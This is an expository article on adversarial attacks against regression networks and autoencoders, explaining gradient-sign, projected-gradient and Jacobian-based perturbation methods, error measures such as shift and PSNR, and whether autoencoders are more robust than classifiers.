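# Adversarial attacks on neural-network regression, and the supposed robustness of autoencoders

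## Regression networks, autoencoders and adversarial perturbations

A regression network is a neural network that outputs one or more continuous numbers, such as a steering angle, a forecast of electricity demand, or the colour of every pixel in a photograph. An adversarial attack on such a network is a small change to its input, chosen to make those numbers badly wrong. Researchers first noticed this vulnerability in deep image classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. They studied attacks on regression later, and *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) still described the topic as one that few had explored. An autoencoder is a regression network that learns to reproduce its own input, and a few early experiments made it look much harder to attack than a classifier.

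### Labels and numbers

Given a photograph of the road ahead of a car, a classifier might output the label "bend to the left", while a regression network might output a steering angle of −12.4 degrees. Both networks compute a function f from many input numbers to some output numbers, and they differ only in the last step. A regression network's outputs are the answer, whereas a classifier's outputs are scores, one per class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

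An attacker can change a classifier's scores a lot without changing the label, as long as the same class still scores highest. Balda and colleagues point out that regression has no natural margin of this kind, so any movement away from the right answer is an error.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is. For regression the usual choice is the squared error,

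L(x, y) = ‖f(x) − y‖²,

where y is the correct output and the double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. If the right angle is −12.4 degrees and the network outputs −10, the loss is 2.4² = 5.76. If the output is an image, the loss adds up the squared differences over all pixels.

A network is a chain of simple operations, nearly all of them differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a tiny change in any weight or input would affect the loss. These responses make up the gradient, and the standard algorithm for computing it is backpropagation. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input so that the loss rises. Attackers of classifiers have to use the gradient of the scores or the loss, because the label jumps from one class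 to another and has no useful gradient. A regression output varies smoothly with the input, so attackers can use its gradient directly.

### The discovery in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

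minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

They could not solve this exactly, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the label l. For every network and every sample they tested, they found a misclassified image that was visually hard to tell from the original. In one figure, the image classifier AlexNet labels a whole column of slightly altered pictures "ostrich".

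On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, adversarial perturbations with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced two small networks with test errors of about 1.6% to 0% accuracy. Distortion here means the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51%. The adversarial perturbations were some fifteen times smaller than this noise but did far more damage because their direction was chosen to cause errors.

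One of the networks in these tests was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, and it is an early source of the idea that autoencoders might be more robust. Perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues had computed for other networks fooled it in 2% to 34.4% of cases, mostly less often than they fooled the rest. They wrote that it "seems most resilient" but is "not fully immune either". Perturbations computed for this network itself fooled it every time, at an average distortion of 0.086. The two small networks were fooled with less distortion, while two plain linear classifiers with strong weight penalties (and much worse accuracy) required 0.1 and 0.14. The autoencoder-based network also produced labels, so the result is weak evidence about autoencoders in their ordinary use.

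A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes it by w·η. If no input may change by more than ε, the most damaging perturbation moves each input by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the output then moves by εmn. For ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, a thousand inputs give a shift of 1, and 150,000 inputs, about the size of a small colour photograph, give a shift of 150, although each input still changes by only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train, and so have the same weakness.

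This argument doesn't depend on labels. A weighted sum is the simplest regression model, so if the explanation is right, regression networks with many inputs should be vulnerable too. The explanation may be incomplete. Balda and colleagues list it among several competing theories and note that later work challenged it. Research on the subject continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses essentially the same notion of an adversarial example as the papers of 2013 and 2014.

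### Measuring the size of a perturbation

An attacker wants a change that a person does not notice. Nobody has a formula for that, so researchers call a perturbation η "small" if its size in some norm is at most a chosen limit ε, called the budget. Three norms are common, and the perturbation η = (0.03, −0.04, 0) of a three-pixel image can illustrate them.

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.07.
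- The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
- The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest single change: 0.04.

The choice of norm affects how the perturbation is spread across pixels. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel, as long as each change is small. An ℓ1 budget tends to produce changes to very few pixels, and an ℓ2 budget falls between the two.

The same perturbation limit also allows very different changes in different norms. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.25 but an ℓ2 norm of 7, because the ℓ2 norm grows with the square root of the number of pixels changed. Two studies that both report "ε = 0.25" may therefore have allowed perturbations of very different sizes.

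### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their explanation into an attack. Near the input x the loss is roughly linear, and the gradient ∇ₓL plays the part of the weights. The best perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget is then

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

which they called the fast gradient sign method. It costs one backpropagation. Suppose the gradient at the three pixels is (2, −0.5, 0.1) and ε is 0.04. The method gives η = (0.04, −0.04, 0.04), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.04 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.104. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.04 the best perturbation points along the gradient itself, about (0.039, −0.010, 0.002), for a rise of 0.083. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.04 everything goes on the most sensitive pixel, for a rise of 0.08.

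The method is crude, but it worked very well on classifiers. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%, and the stronger network assigned an average confidence of 97.6% to its wrong labels. An ε of 0.25 is large for a photograph, but the digits remain readable because their pixels are almost all black or white. For GoogLeNet, a network for ordinary photographs, their example used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. When they trained the stronger network with random noise of the same size as the attack, its error rate on attacked digits was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Random noise mostly cancels out in a weighted sum, so it rarely comes near the damaging direction.

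The weak point of a single step is that the gradient describes the loss only close to x. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it, in essence, as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the result back inside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is simple clipping. If a pixel started at 0.50, the budget is 0.04 and the steps have carried it to 0.55, the projection sets it to 0.54. (The name says "descent" because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss. The loss itself goes up.) Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the whole run from several such points.

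No attack of this kind is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients will not do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, much worse points could still exist. Their evidence comes from classifiers with a classification loss, so a researcher would have to check whether it holds for an autoencoder.

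Both methods need the network's weights to compute the gradient, which makes them white-box attacks. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, and has to query the network on chosen inputs or compute a perturbation on another network and hope that it transfers. White-box access makes attacks more effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier for small colour photographs to withstand attack, and its accuracy was 46% against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. Attacks also differ in their aim. The search by Szegedy and colleagues was targeted, since it sought one particular wrong label, while the fast gradient sign method in the form above is untargeted and only raises the error.

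### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder e turns the input x into a latent code z = e(x), usually a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder d turns the code into an output the same size as x. The whole network is f(x) = d(e(x)), and it is trained to make f(x) close to x. In Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, for instance, the encoder compresses the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit into 20 latent variables.

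An autoencoder is constrained so that it has to find regularities in the data, such as the fact that digits consist of strokes. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) notes that an unconstrained network could reproduce its input perfectly by copying it, and would learn nothing of use. The copying network is still a useful baseline, because its output changes by exactly as much as its input, so an attack on it achieves no amplification.

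A plain autoencoder has one definite code for each input and trains on the reconstruction error alone, typically the squared error ‖f(x) − x‖².

A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input, such as an image with some pixels blanked out, and has to reconstruct the clean original. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues introduced it in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* to obtain representations "robust to partial corruption of the input pattern". *Representation Learning* (2012) explains that the network can't just copy its input and must capture the structure of the data to undo the corruption. However, the corruption is random, and the experiments on classifiers give reason to doubt that training on it makes a network robust to adversarial perturbations.

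A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, has an encoder that outputs a probability distribution over codes. In the standard version this is a Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent number, and the network draws the code as z = μ + σ × noise. The training loss has two terms. One is the reconstruction error. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For these Gaussians it equals

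½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

summed over the latent numbers. A latent number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input costs nothing, but it is then pure noise and carries no information about the input. Training has to trade the one term against the other, and the result is a set of somewhat blurred codes packed around the origin. It is easy to see why someone might expect such a network to shrug off small changes to its input.

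For an attacker, an autoencoder hardly differs from other regression networks. Its output is a list of continuous numbers, and its loss measures the distance between that output and the correct answer, which is the input itself (y = x). Balda and colleagues treat autoencoding as regression for this reason, although textbooks often separate the two. MIT's *Autoencoders*, a chapter of lecture notes, covers autoencoders under unsupervised learning, where the data has inputs but no labels. Balda and colleagues also note that an attacker always knows the correct output of an autoencoder, but generally doesn't know the true colours when attacking a network that colours black-and-white photographs.

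The two questions here are whether the weakness of classifiers carries over to networks with continuous outputs, and whether autoencoders escape it. Published statements seem to conflict. Tabacof and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are "much more robust to the attack than classifiers", while Balda and colleagues reported that autoencoding and image colouring "suffer from adversarial perturbations as well". Both can be true, since a network may be harder to fool than a classifier and still be easy to fool. The attacks also differed, because Tabacof and colleagues tried to make the autoencoder reconstruct a particular other image, while Balda and colleagues had the much easier goal of making the output as wrong as possible.

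## What counts as an adversarial error when the output is a number

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. In regression, a change in the output isn't enough, because a steering angle that moves from −12.4 to −12.3 degrees has changed too little to count as a successful attack. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression has no formal definition of an adversarial attack. Researchers have used several definitions, which can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

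### Three measures of error

Let g be the true function, which gives the correct answer for every input, and let f be the network meant to approximate it. After the attacker adds η to the input x, the new output f(x + η) can be compared with three things.

- The shift, |f(x+η) − f(x)|, is the distance from the network's own earlier output.
- The original-target error, |f(x+η) − g(x)|, is the distance from the correct answer for the unchanged input.
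- The new-target error, |f(x+η) − g(x+η)|, is the distance from the correct answer for the input that the network actually received.

If the output is a list of numbers, the bars stand for a norm. The attacker looks for the η within the budget that maximizes the chosen quantity.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found the same three comparisons in the literature on classifiers and noted that they extend to any loss function. They recommend the new-target version because only it guarantees that the network's answer is wrong. It is also the hardest to compute. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually have no labels for perturbed inputs.

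Work on regression therefore mostly uses the other two. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar maximise the shift in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018), as do Zhang, Keung and colleagues in *UniAda* (2026), an attack on driving networks. The shift is practical because computing it doesn't require the correct answer. In their later paper, Balda and colleagues start from the original-target error, but for image colouring they replace the unknown target with f(x), which gives the shift again.

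The three measures are often close. By the triangle inequality, the shift and the original-target error differ by at most |f(x) − g(x)|, the network's error before any attack. The original-target and new-target errors differ by at most |g(x+η) − g(x)|, the distance the correct answer moves. The choice of measure therefore matters little if the network is accurate and the correct answer hardly moves.

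Photographs usually meet the second condition, since faint noise in a picture of a road doesn't change where the road goes. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) includes the condition in its definition and says that most earlier studies had assumed it without stating it when they limited the size of the perturbation. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, made the same assumption for tables of data such as house prices. They conceded in a footnote that it is "not absolutely true" and that they adopted it for simplicity, because they did not know g.

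### Steep functions and copying networks

Simple functions show where the measures part. The table takes x = 1 and η = 0.01.

| Correct function | Network | Shift | Original-target error | New-target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) = 100x | f(x) = 100x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| g(x) = 100x | f(x) = 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| g(x) = 100 | f(x) = 100x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g(x) = x | f(x) = x | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| g(x) = x | f(x) = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

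When the correct function is 100x, a perfect network's output has to change by 1. Judged by the shift or the original-target error, that network looks a hundred times as sensitive as it should be, while a flat network that ignores its input looks ideal. Only the new-target error is low for the perfect network and high for the flat one. In the third row, the correct answer stays the same but the network's output changes, and all three measures indicate a fault.

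Nguyen and Raff discuss the flat network explicitly, observing that a constant function cannot be attacked but is useless. Their defence penalises a network during training when its output changes with the input, and they wanted to exempt the change that g itself requires. They did not have g, so they estimated this change from the training data. If a house's price differs by $2,000 from that of the most similar house in the data, the network's prediction may change by up to $2,000 around that input without a penalty. This allowance is a rough stand-in for the new-target error, but they used it only for training and scored their networks against the original target.

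The original-target error treats the flat network more fairly when it is averaged over many inputs. The constant output of 100 is correct at x = 1, but it is wrong by 100 at x = 2 even without an attack. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) relates the average worst-case squared original-target error to the sum of two terms, the average squared distance between f(x) and g(x) and the average worst squared shift within the budget. The error is at least one fifth of that sum and at most twice the sum. A network therefore has to be both accurate and stable to do well by this measure.

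Peng and Yang also distinguish g(x) from the recorded value y, which includes noise. An attack that maximises the distance from y assumes that the attacker knows y, but nobody knows y when forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand. Choosing between g(x) and y has little effect on the final score, because the average worst-case absolute error against y exceeds the one against g(x) by at most the average size of the noise.

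The shift can also make a network look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" exactly when every switch on some list is on, and applied them to random settings of the switches. Suppose the true list has 10 switches and the learned list has 100. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 50 switches on average to change the learned rule's answer, but needs to flip at most about 11 to reach a setting where that answer is wrong.

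An autoencoder's task is g(x) = x, so the correct answer for the changed input is x + η, and this is a rare case in which anyone can compute the new-target error. A network that copies its input has a new-target error of zero whatever the attacker does, but its shift and original-target error both equal ‖η‖. A denoising autoencoder that removes η completely has a new-target error of ‖η‖, while its shift and original-target error are zero. Neither network is malfunctioning, and which error is the right measure depends on whether η is damage the network should repair or part of the image it should reproduce. Training a plain autoencoder does not settle this.

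For an autoencoder, the original-target and new-target errors can differ by at most ‖η‖, the length of the perturbation. If a perturbation of length 0.5 leads to a reconstruction at distance 5 from the original image, that reconstruction is at least 4.5 from the perturbed image, so the attack has done real harm by either measure. If the reconstruction is only 0.5 from the original image, the network may simply have copied its input.

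### Success thresholds and relative error

To say that an attack succeeded, a researcher has to choose a threshold. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) requires the output to move by at least a set amount θ. Zhang and colleagues also use a threshold, and report that their attack moved the steering angle by more than 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of images. At that threshold, a shift of 3.4 degrees would be a failure, and a shift of 29 degrees would count the same as one of 3.6. They give success rates at four thresholds together with the mean error, which is better than either figure alone. A mean of 3 degrees could come from 3 degrees on every image or from 30 degrees on one image in ten, and the second is surely worse for a car.

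*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which attacks networks that read electrical recordings of the brain, reverses the procedure. It fixes a threshold t and searches for the smallest perturbation that pushes the output to at least t above the correct value. Because t is measured from the correct value, any upward error the network already makes counts toward it. If t is 1 and the network is already 0.8 too high, the perturbation has to add only 0.2.

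Thresholds in degrees or dollars don't carry over from one task to another, so some researchers use relative error, the change in the output divided by the size of the output. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, give an example from tsunami prediction, in which a 0.5% change in the measurements counted as adversarial if it changed the predicted sea surface by 30%. They call this reasonable because the underlying physics is stable, in effect claiming that g would not have changed so much. They also say that a researcher has to choose a new percentage for every data set and task.

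Relative error is misleading when the original value is near zero. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the steering angle goes from 0.1 to 21 degrees, a relative change of 20,900%. The same 20.9-degree shift from 45 degrees would be a relative change of 46%, although the car would be just as far off course.

### Mean squared error and PSNR

The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared errors over all outputs or all test inputs, so its units are the square of the output's units. Nguyen and Raff attacked undefended networks on several data sets with projected gradient descent. The MSE rose from 14.7 to 48.9 for Boston house prices, from 1,840 to 2,010 for the number of murders in American communities, and from 0.000139 to 0.0132 for a coefficient that describes the wear of a ship's turbine. The murder network had the largest increase in MSE but the smallest ratio of attacked to original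 MSE, 1.09, while the turbine network's MSE rose about 95-fold. A ranking of these networks by robustness therefore depends on whether it uses the increase or the ratio.

The square root of the MSE is easier to interpret because it is in the original units. For the Boston houses it rose from about $3,800 to about $7,000. Squaring gives great weight to rare large errors. One error of 10 among a hundred outputs, with the rest correct, yields the same MSE as a hundred errors of 1.

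For images the common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( M² / MSE ),

where M is the largest possible pixel value. The result is in decibels (dB), and higher is better. With pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to 20 dB and an MSE of 0.001 to 30 dB. Balda and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm, but they report their results in decibels, so a drop of 10 dB in their graphs is a tenfold rise in the MSE.

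A PSNR measured only after the attack reflects both the damage from the attack and the error the network made without it. Suppose one autoencoder falls from 20 to 18 dB and another from 40 to 25 dB. The attack raised the first one's MSE by about 58% and multiplied the second one's by about 32, yet the second still produces better pictures. Measuring the attack's effect requires the PSNR before and after, but the value after is mostly enough to judge whether the output is still usable.

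PSNR also doesn't depend on where the errors are. If 20 of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit turn from black to white, the PSNR is about 16 dB, and those pixels might be enough to close the gaps in a 3 and make it an 8. A grey haze of 0.16 over the whole image gives the same PSNR but leaves the digit legible. Averaging PSNR over several images can also largely hide a few badly damaged ones. The mean of 10 dB and 40 dB is 25 dB, but the mean of the two MSEs corresponds to only 13 dB.

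### Why random noise is the needed control

Almost any change to the input moves a regression output a little, so random noise might also produce error that grows with the allowed perturbation size. To show that an attack does more than noise, a study has to compare it with random noise of the same size.

Balda and colleagues built such a control for each kind of budget. For an ℓ2 budget, they drew a random Gaussian vector and rescaled it to length ε. For an ℓ∞ budget, they changed every pixel by +ε or −ε with equal probability. For attacks on a limited number of pixels, they made the same random changes to that many randomly chosen pixels. The ±ε noise is a fair match for the fast gradient sign method because both normally change every pixel by the full ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε would stay within the same ℓ∞ budget, but its ℓ2 norm would be only about 58% as large, so the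 attack would look stronger than it is.

This control handles some of the hard cases well. For f(x) = 100x with a single input, a random step of ±ε moves the output by 100ε, as far as the best attack does. Under an ℓ2 budget, the output of an autoencoder that copies its input also moves as far for a random step as for the best attack of the same size, so the attacker gains nothing from choosing the direction in either case.

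Still, a gap between attack and noise doesn't prove that the network is at fault. Suppose an input has 784 numbers and only the first matters, with g(x) = 100x₁. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 change of ε can move a perfect network's output by 100ε by changing only that first number, but random noise of length ε typically moves it by only 100ε/28, since 28 is the square root of 784. Conversely, a network that overreacts equally in all directions shows no gap. The noise control isolates the effect of choosing the direction but doesn't establish how far the output should move. Nguyen and Raff don't compare their attacks with noise, so their figures don't show how much of the damage ordinary noise would have done.

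### Budgets for tables and sensor readings

For photographs, the rough justification for the perturbation budget is that a person should not see the change, though Johnson and Rim observe that the budgets now customary are well beyond that point. This justification does not carry over to a row in a table, which has no appearance to preserve. Nguyen and Raff allowed every feature to change by up to 0.1 after normalisation. If normalisation means division by the standard deviation, as it commonly does, an attacker could simultaneously shift a community's income per head, its police budget and some 99 other features by a tenth of a standard deviation each. Whether anybody would notice depends on who checks the table and what they compare it with.

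A small change to an input may be impossible, such as one that turns a count into a fraction, or it may be a real difference that should change the prediction, such as a town being slightly richer. For sensor readings, the instrument's measurement error would be a more meaningful limit, because smaller changes could occur without an attacker. A general budget such as 0.1 has no such interpretation until somebody converts it back into volts or metres.

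### Comparing a regression network with a classifier

The claim that autoencoders are more robust than classifiers requires a common scale, and the usual scores don't provide one. For classifiers, Balda and colleagues report the fooling ratio, the percentage of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. This ratio exceeds 99% for LeNet-5, a classifier for MNIST digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.164. For autoencoders they report PSNR, which is measured in decibels, and no formula converts a percentage of changed labels into decibels. They nevertheless describe two of their autoencoder experiments as in line with the view that autoencoders tend to be more robust than classifiers.

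Setting a threshold for the output shift turns the regression result into a success rate, as in classification, but the choice of threshold then determines which network appears more robust. Suppose an autoencoder's output moves five times as far as its input, and a classifier for the same images changes its label when the perturbation reaches a length of 0.4. If an output shift of 1 counts as a success, the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.2, so the autoencoder appears weaker than the classifier. Raising the threshold to 5 raises the required perturbation to 1, and the same autoencoder appears stronger.

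A researcher could instead run a classifier on the autoencoder's reconstructions and count how often the label changes. This gives both networks the same kind of score, but the score depends partly on the added classifier's weaknesses, and a badly blurred digit may keep its label. Another option is to treat the attacked classifier's raw scores as a regression output and measure how far they move. The scale of those scores is arbitrary, however, because multiplying them all by ten changes no labels. An autoencoder's input and output are both pixels, so the ratio of output change to input change is easy to interpret. For a classifier's scores or a steering angle, that ratio depends on the units. Dividing the attack's effect by the effect of equal-sized random noise on the same network removes the units, but the result compares only how much each network's output depends on the direction of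 the perturbation.

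## How perturbations are computed for regression outputs

Given a measure of error and a budget, the attacker has to find the perturbation within that budget that makes the error largest. Trying every perturbation is impossible even for a small image, so Balda and colleagues approximate the network near x with a linear function, for which the worst perturbation often has a simple formula. The short derivation also shows when faster gradient attacks work on a regression network and when they fail.

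### From the squared error to the Jacobian

The attacker's problem is

maximise ‖y − f(x+η)‖² subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct output for the unchanged input and ‖η‖ is whichever norm defines the budget. Because f is a deep network, the error can have many separate peaks within the budget, and no formula gives the highest one.

For small η, however, the network behaves almost like a linear function:

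f(x+η) ≈ f(x) + Jη.

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Each row is therefore the gradient of one output, and each column describes how all the outputs respond to one input.

With this approximation the squared error becomes

‖f(x) − y‖² + 2(f(x) − y)ᵀJη + ‖Jη‖².

The first term is the error before the attack, which the attacker can't affect. The middle term is positive when the perturbation pushes the output further in the direction of its existing error. The last term is the squared distance the output moves.

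Maximising this expression is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The attacker often doesn't know y either. Balda and colleagues therefore assume that the network is accurate, y ≈ f(x), so that the middle term disappears. What remains is

maximise ‖Jη‖² subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

The assumption matters most when η is small, because the middle term shrinks in proportion to η while the last term shrinks with its square. Suppose the output is already off by 0.1 and the budget allows the attacker to move it by 0.01. The middle term can then reach 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002, while the last term is only 0.0001, so the simplified problem leaves out most of the possible change in the error. The simplification is suitable when the network is accurate and the attack is strong enough to move the output well beyond its ordinary error. It is also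 suitable when the attacker only wants the largest shift in the output, since that goal defines y as f(x).

Doubling η doubles Jη, so the best perturbation always uses the whole budget. The largest possible ‖Jη‖ is ε times an operator norm of J, which depends only on J and the chosen norm. This operator norm is the worst-case gain in the linear approximation. An autoencoder that copies its input has a worst-case gain of 1 under an ℓ2 budget, because Jη = η.

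### The worst perturbation under three budgets

Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best perturbation points in the direction that J stretches most. This direction is the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue (an eigenvector is a direction that a matrix rescales without turning). The attacker scales it to length ε and can use either sign. The gain is the square root of the eigenvalue, which is the largest singular value of J. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua et al., 2025) uses the same kind of directions, the right singular vectors of a Jacobian, to attack image classifiers.

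Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker finds the longest column of J and changes only the corresponding input, by ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best perturbation changes every input by the full ε, and the attacker only has to choose the signs.

A network with two inputs and two outputs shows all three solutions. Let

J = [[2, 2], [1, −1]], so that JᵀJ = [[5, 3], [3, 5]].

JᵀJ has eigenvalue 8 in the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 2 in the direction (1, −1). The results below use ε = 0.1.

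| Budget | Best perturbation η | Change in output Jη | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.071, 0.071) | (0.283, 0) | 0.283 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.224 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 |

Both columns have length √5, so under the ℓ1 budget, changing the second input would move the output as far as changing the first. The ℓ∞ attack moves the output further than the ℓ2 attack only because its budget allows a longer perturbation in the same direction. A random perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1 moves this output by a root-mean-square distance of 0.224, so with two inputs the attacker gains little from choosing the direction.

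Choosing the signs is easy with two inputs, but a 784-pixel image has more than 10²³⁵ possible sign patterns. Two inputs should get the same sign if their columns point roughly the same way, and opposite signs if their columns point in roughly opposite ways. With many inputs, usually no pattern satisfies every pair. Balda and colleagues note that this is related to MaxCut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest total weight. In the attack, the two groups are the inputs that are raised and those that are lowered. The general problem is NP-hard. A standard approximation, semidefinite programming, takes time that grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs multiplies the time by 64.

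Balda and colleagues use a greedy rule instead. They sort the columns of J from longest to shortest and give the first input a plus sign. Each later input then gets the sign that makes its column agree with the sum so far:

ρₖ = sign( (ρ₁J₁ + … + ρₖ₋₁Jₖ₋₁)ᵀ Jₖ ),

where Jₖ is the k-th column in this order and ρₖ is its sign. In the example, the inner product of the columns (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 3, so both inputs get a plus and the rule finds the best answer.

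The greedy rule doesn't always find the signs that give the longest sum. For the columns (10, 0), (1, 9) and (6, −6), it assigns three plus signs, giving a sum of (17, 3), with length 17.3. A minus sign on the second column would give (15, −15), with length 21.2. Balda and colleagues say that the greedy solution isn't guaranteed to be optimal, so a network attacked this way may look more robust than it is.

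### The gradient version and its trap

The Jacobian J can be too large to store. Balda and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder for colour images of 680 by 480 pixels. It has 979,200 inputs and as many outputs, so J has nearly a trillion entries and would take almost 4 terabytes at four bytes each. For an MNIST autoencoder, J has only 614,656 entries and fits easily.

The cheaper method makes a linear approximation of the loss rather than of the network. At η = 0 the gradient of the squared error is

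2Jᵀ(f(x) − y),

and backpropagation computes this product without ever writing out J. The attacker then maximises the product of the gradient and η. This has the same exact solution for each budget as an attack on a classifier. (The summary table in the paper by Balda and colleagues appears to swap the two methods, pairing the gradient formula with the Jacobian problem and the eigenvector and greedy solutions with the gradient problem. Their derivations support the pairing given here.)

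The gradient method keeps the middle term of the expanded error and drops the last one, so it increases the existing error even when another direction would increase the total error more. In the two-input example, suppose f(x) − y = (0, 0.1). The gradient is then (0.2, −0.2), and the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 gives η = (0.1, −0.1), which raises the error from 0.1 to 0.3. The perturbation (0.1, 0.1) would have raised it to 0.41.

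A worse problem arises when the attacker doesn't know y and uses f(x) in its place. Then f(x) − y is zero, so the loss is at its minimum at η = 0 and its gradient there is zero. The fast gradient sign method returns no perturbation, and a researcher who overlooks this could record the network as perfectly robust. For an autoencoder, the attacker can use the known target y = x, which normally gives a nonzero gradient. But if the reconstruction is nearly perfect, the gradient is tiny and its direction depends on the small remaining error.

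Balda and colleagues avoid the trap by computing the gradient at a random nearby point η̃. The output there differs from f(x) by about Jη̃, so the gradient is about

2JᵀJη̃.

Multiplying a random vector by JᵀJ, the matrix from the ℓ2 solution, gives more weight to its components along the most sensitive directions. In the example, it multiplies the component along (1, 1) by 8 and the component along (1, −1) by 2. A start at (0.01, 0) gives the gradient (0.1, 0.06). Since both entries are positive, the ℓ∞ attack finds the best perturbation, (0.1, 0.1). A start at (0.01, −0.01) gives the gradient (0.04, −0.04) and leads to the weaker perturbation (0.1, −0.1), which moves the output by 0.2 instead of 0.4. About 16% of random starting directions lead to the weaker perturbation, so it helps to try several starts.

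The full algorithm repeats this step T times.

1. Start with η = 0.
2. Add a small random vector to the current η, and compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Find the step of size ε/T that the gradient predicts will raise the loss most.
4. Add this step to η, without the random vector, and go back to step 2.

The steps add up to at most ε, so the attacker doesn't need to project the result back inside the budget. The price is that every step uses up part of the allowance. Projected gradient descent commonly takes steps that add up to more than ε and can therefore recover from a bad start more easily. (As printed, the algorithm returns the perturbation before the final step, which for T = 1 would be no perturbation. This is presumably a slip.)

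Balda and colleagues did not build an iterative version of the Jacobian method. After one step the output has moved away from y, so the middle term is no longer zero and the simple formulas don't apply. In their tests on an MNIST autoencoder, the single-step Jacobian attack was still competitive with the iterative gradient attack.

### Why many inputs help the attacker

The weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain attacks on classifiers also shows how much more an attack can move an output than noise of the same size. For a linear network with one output and 10,000 weights of size 0.01, the worst perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 moves the output by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Noise that changes each input by 0.01 with a random sign typically moves the output by about 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, a hundredth as much, because its effect grows only with the square root of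 the number of inputs.

A network with only 100 inputs and weights of size 0.1 has a weight vector of the same length as before, 1. A perturbation with random signs still moves the output by about 0.01, but the worst perturbation moves it by only 0.1. Going from 100 to 10,000 inputs makes the attack ten times stronger and leaves the effect of noise unchanged, so tests with random noise would not detect the difference.

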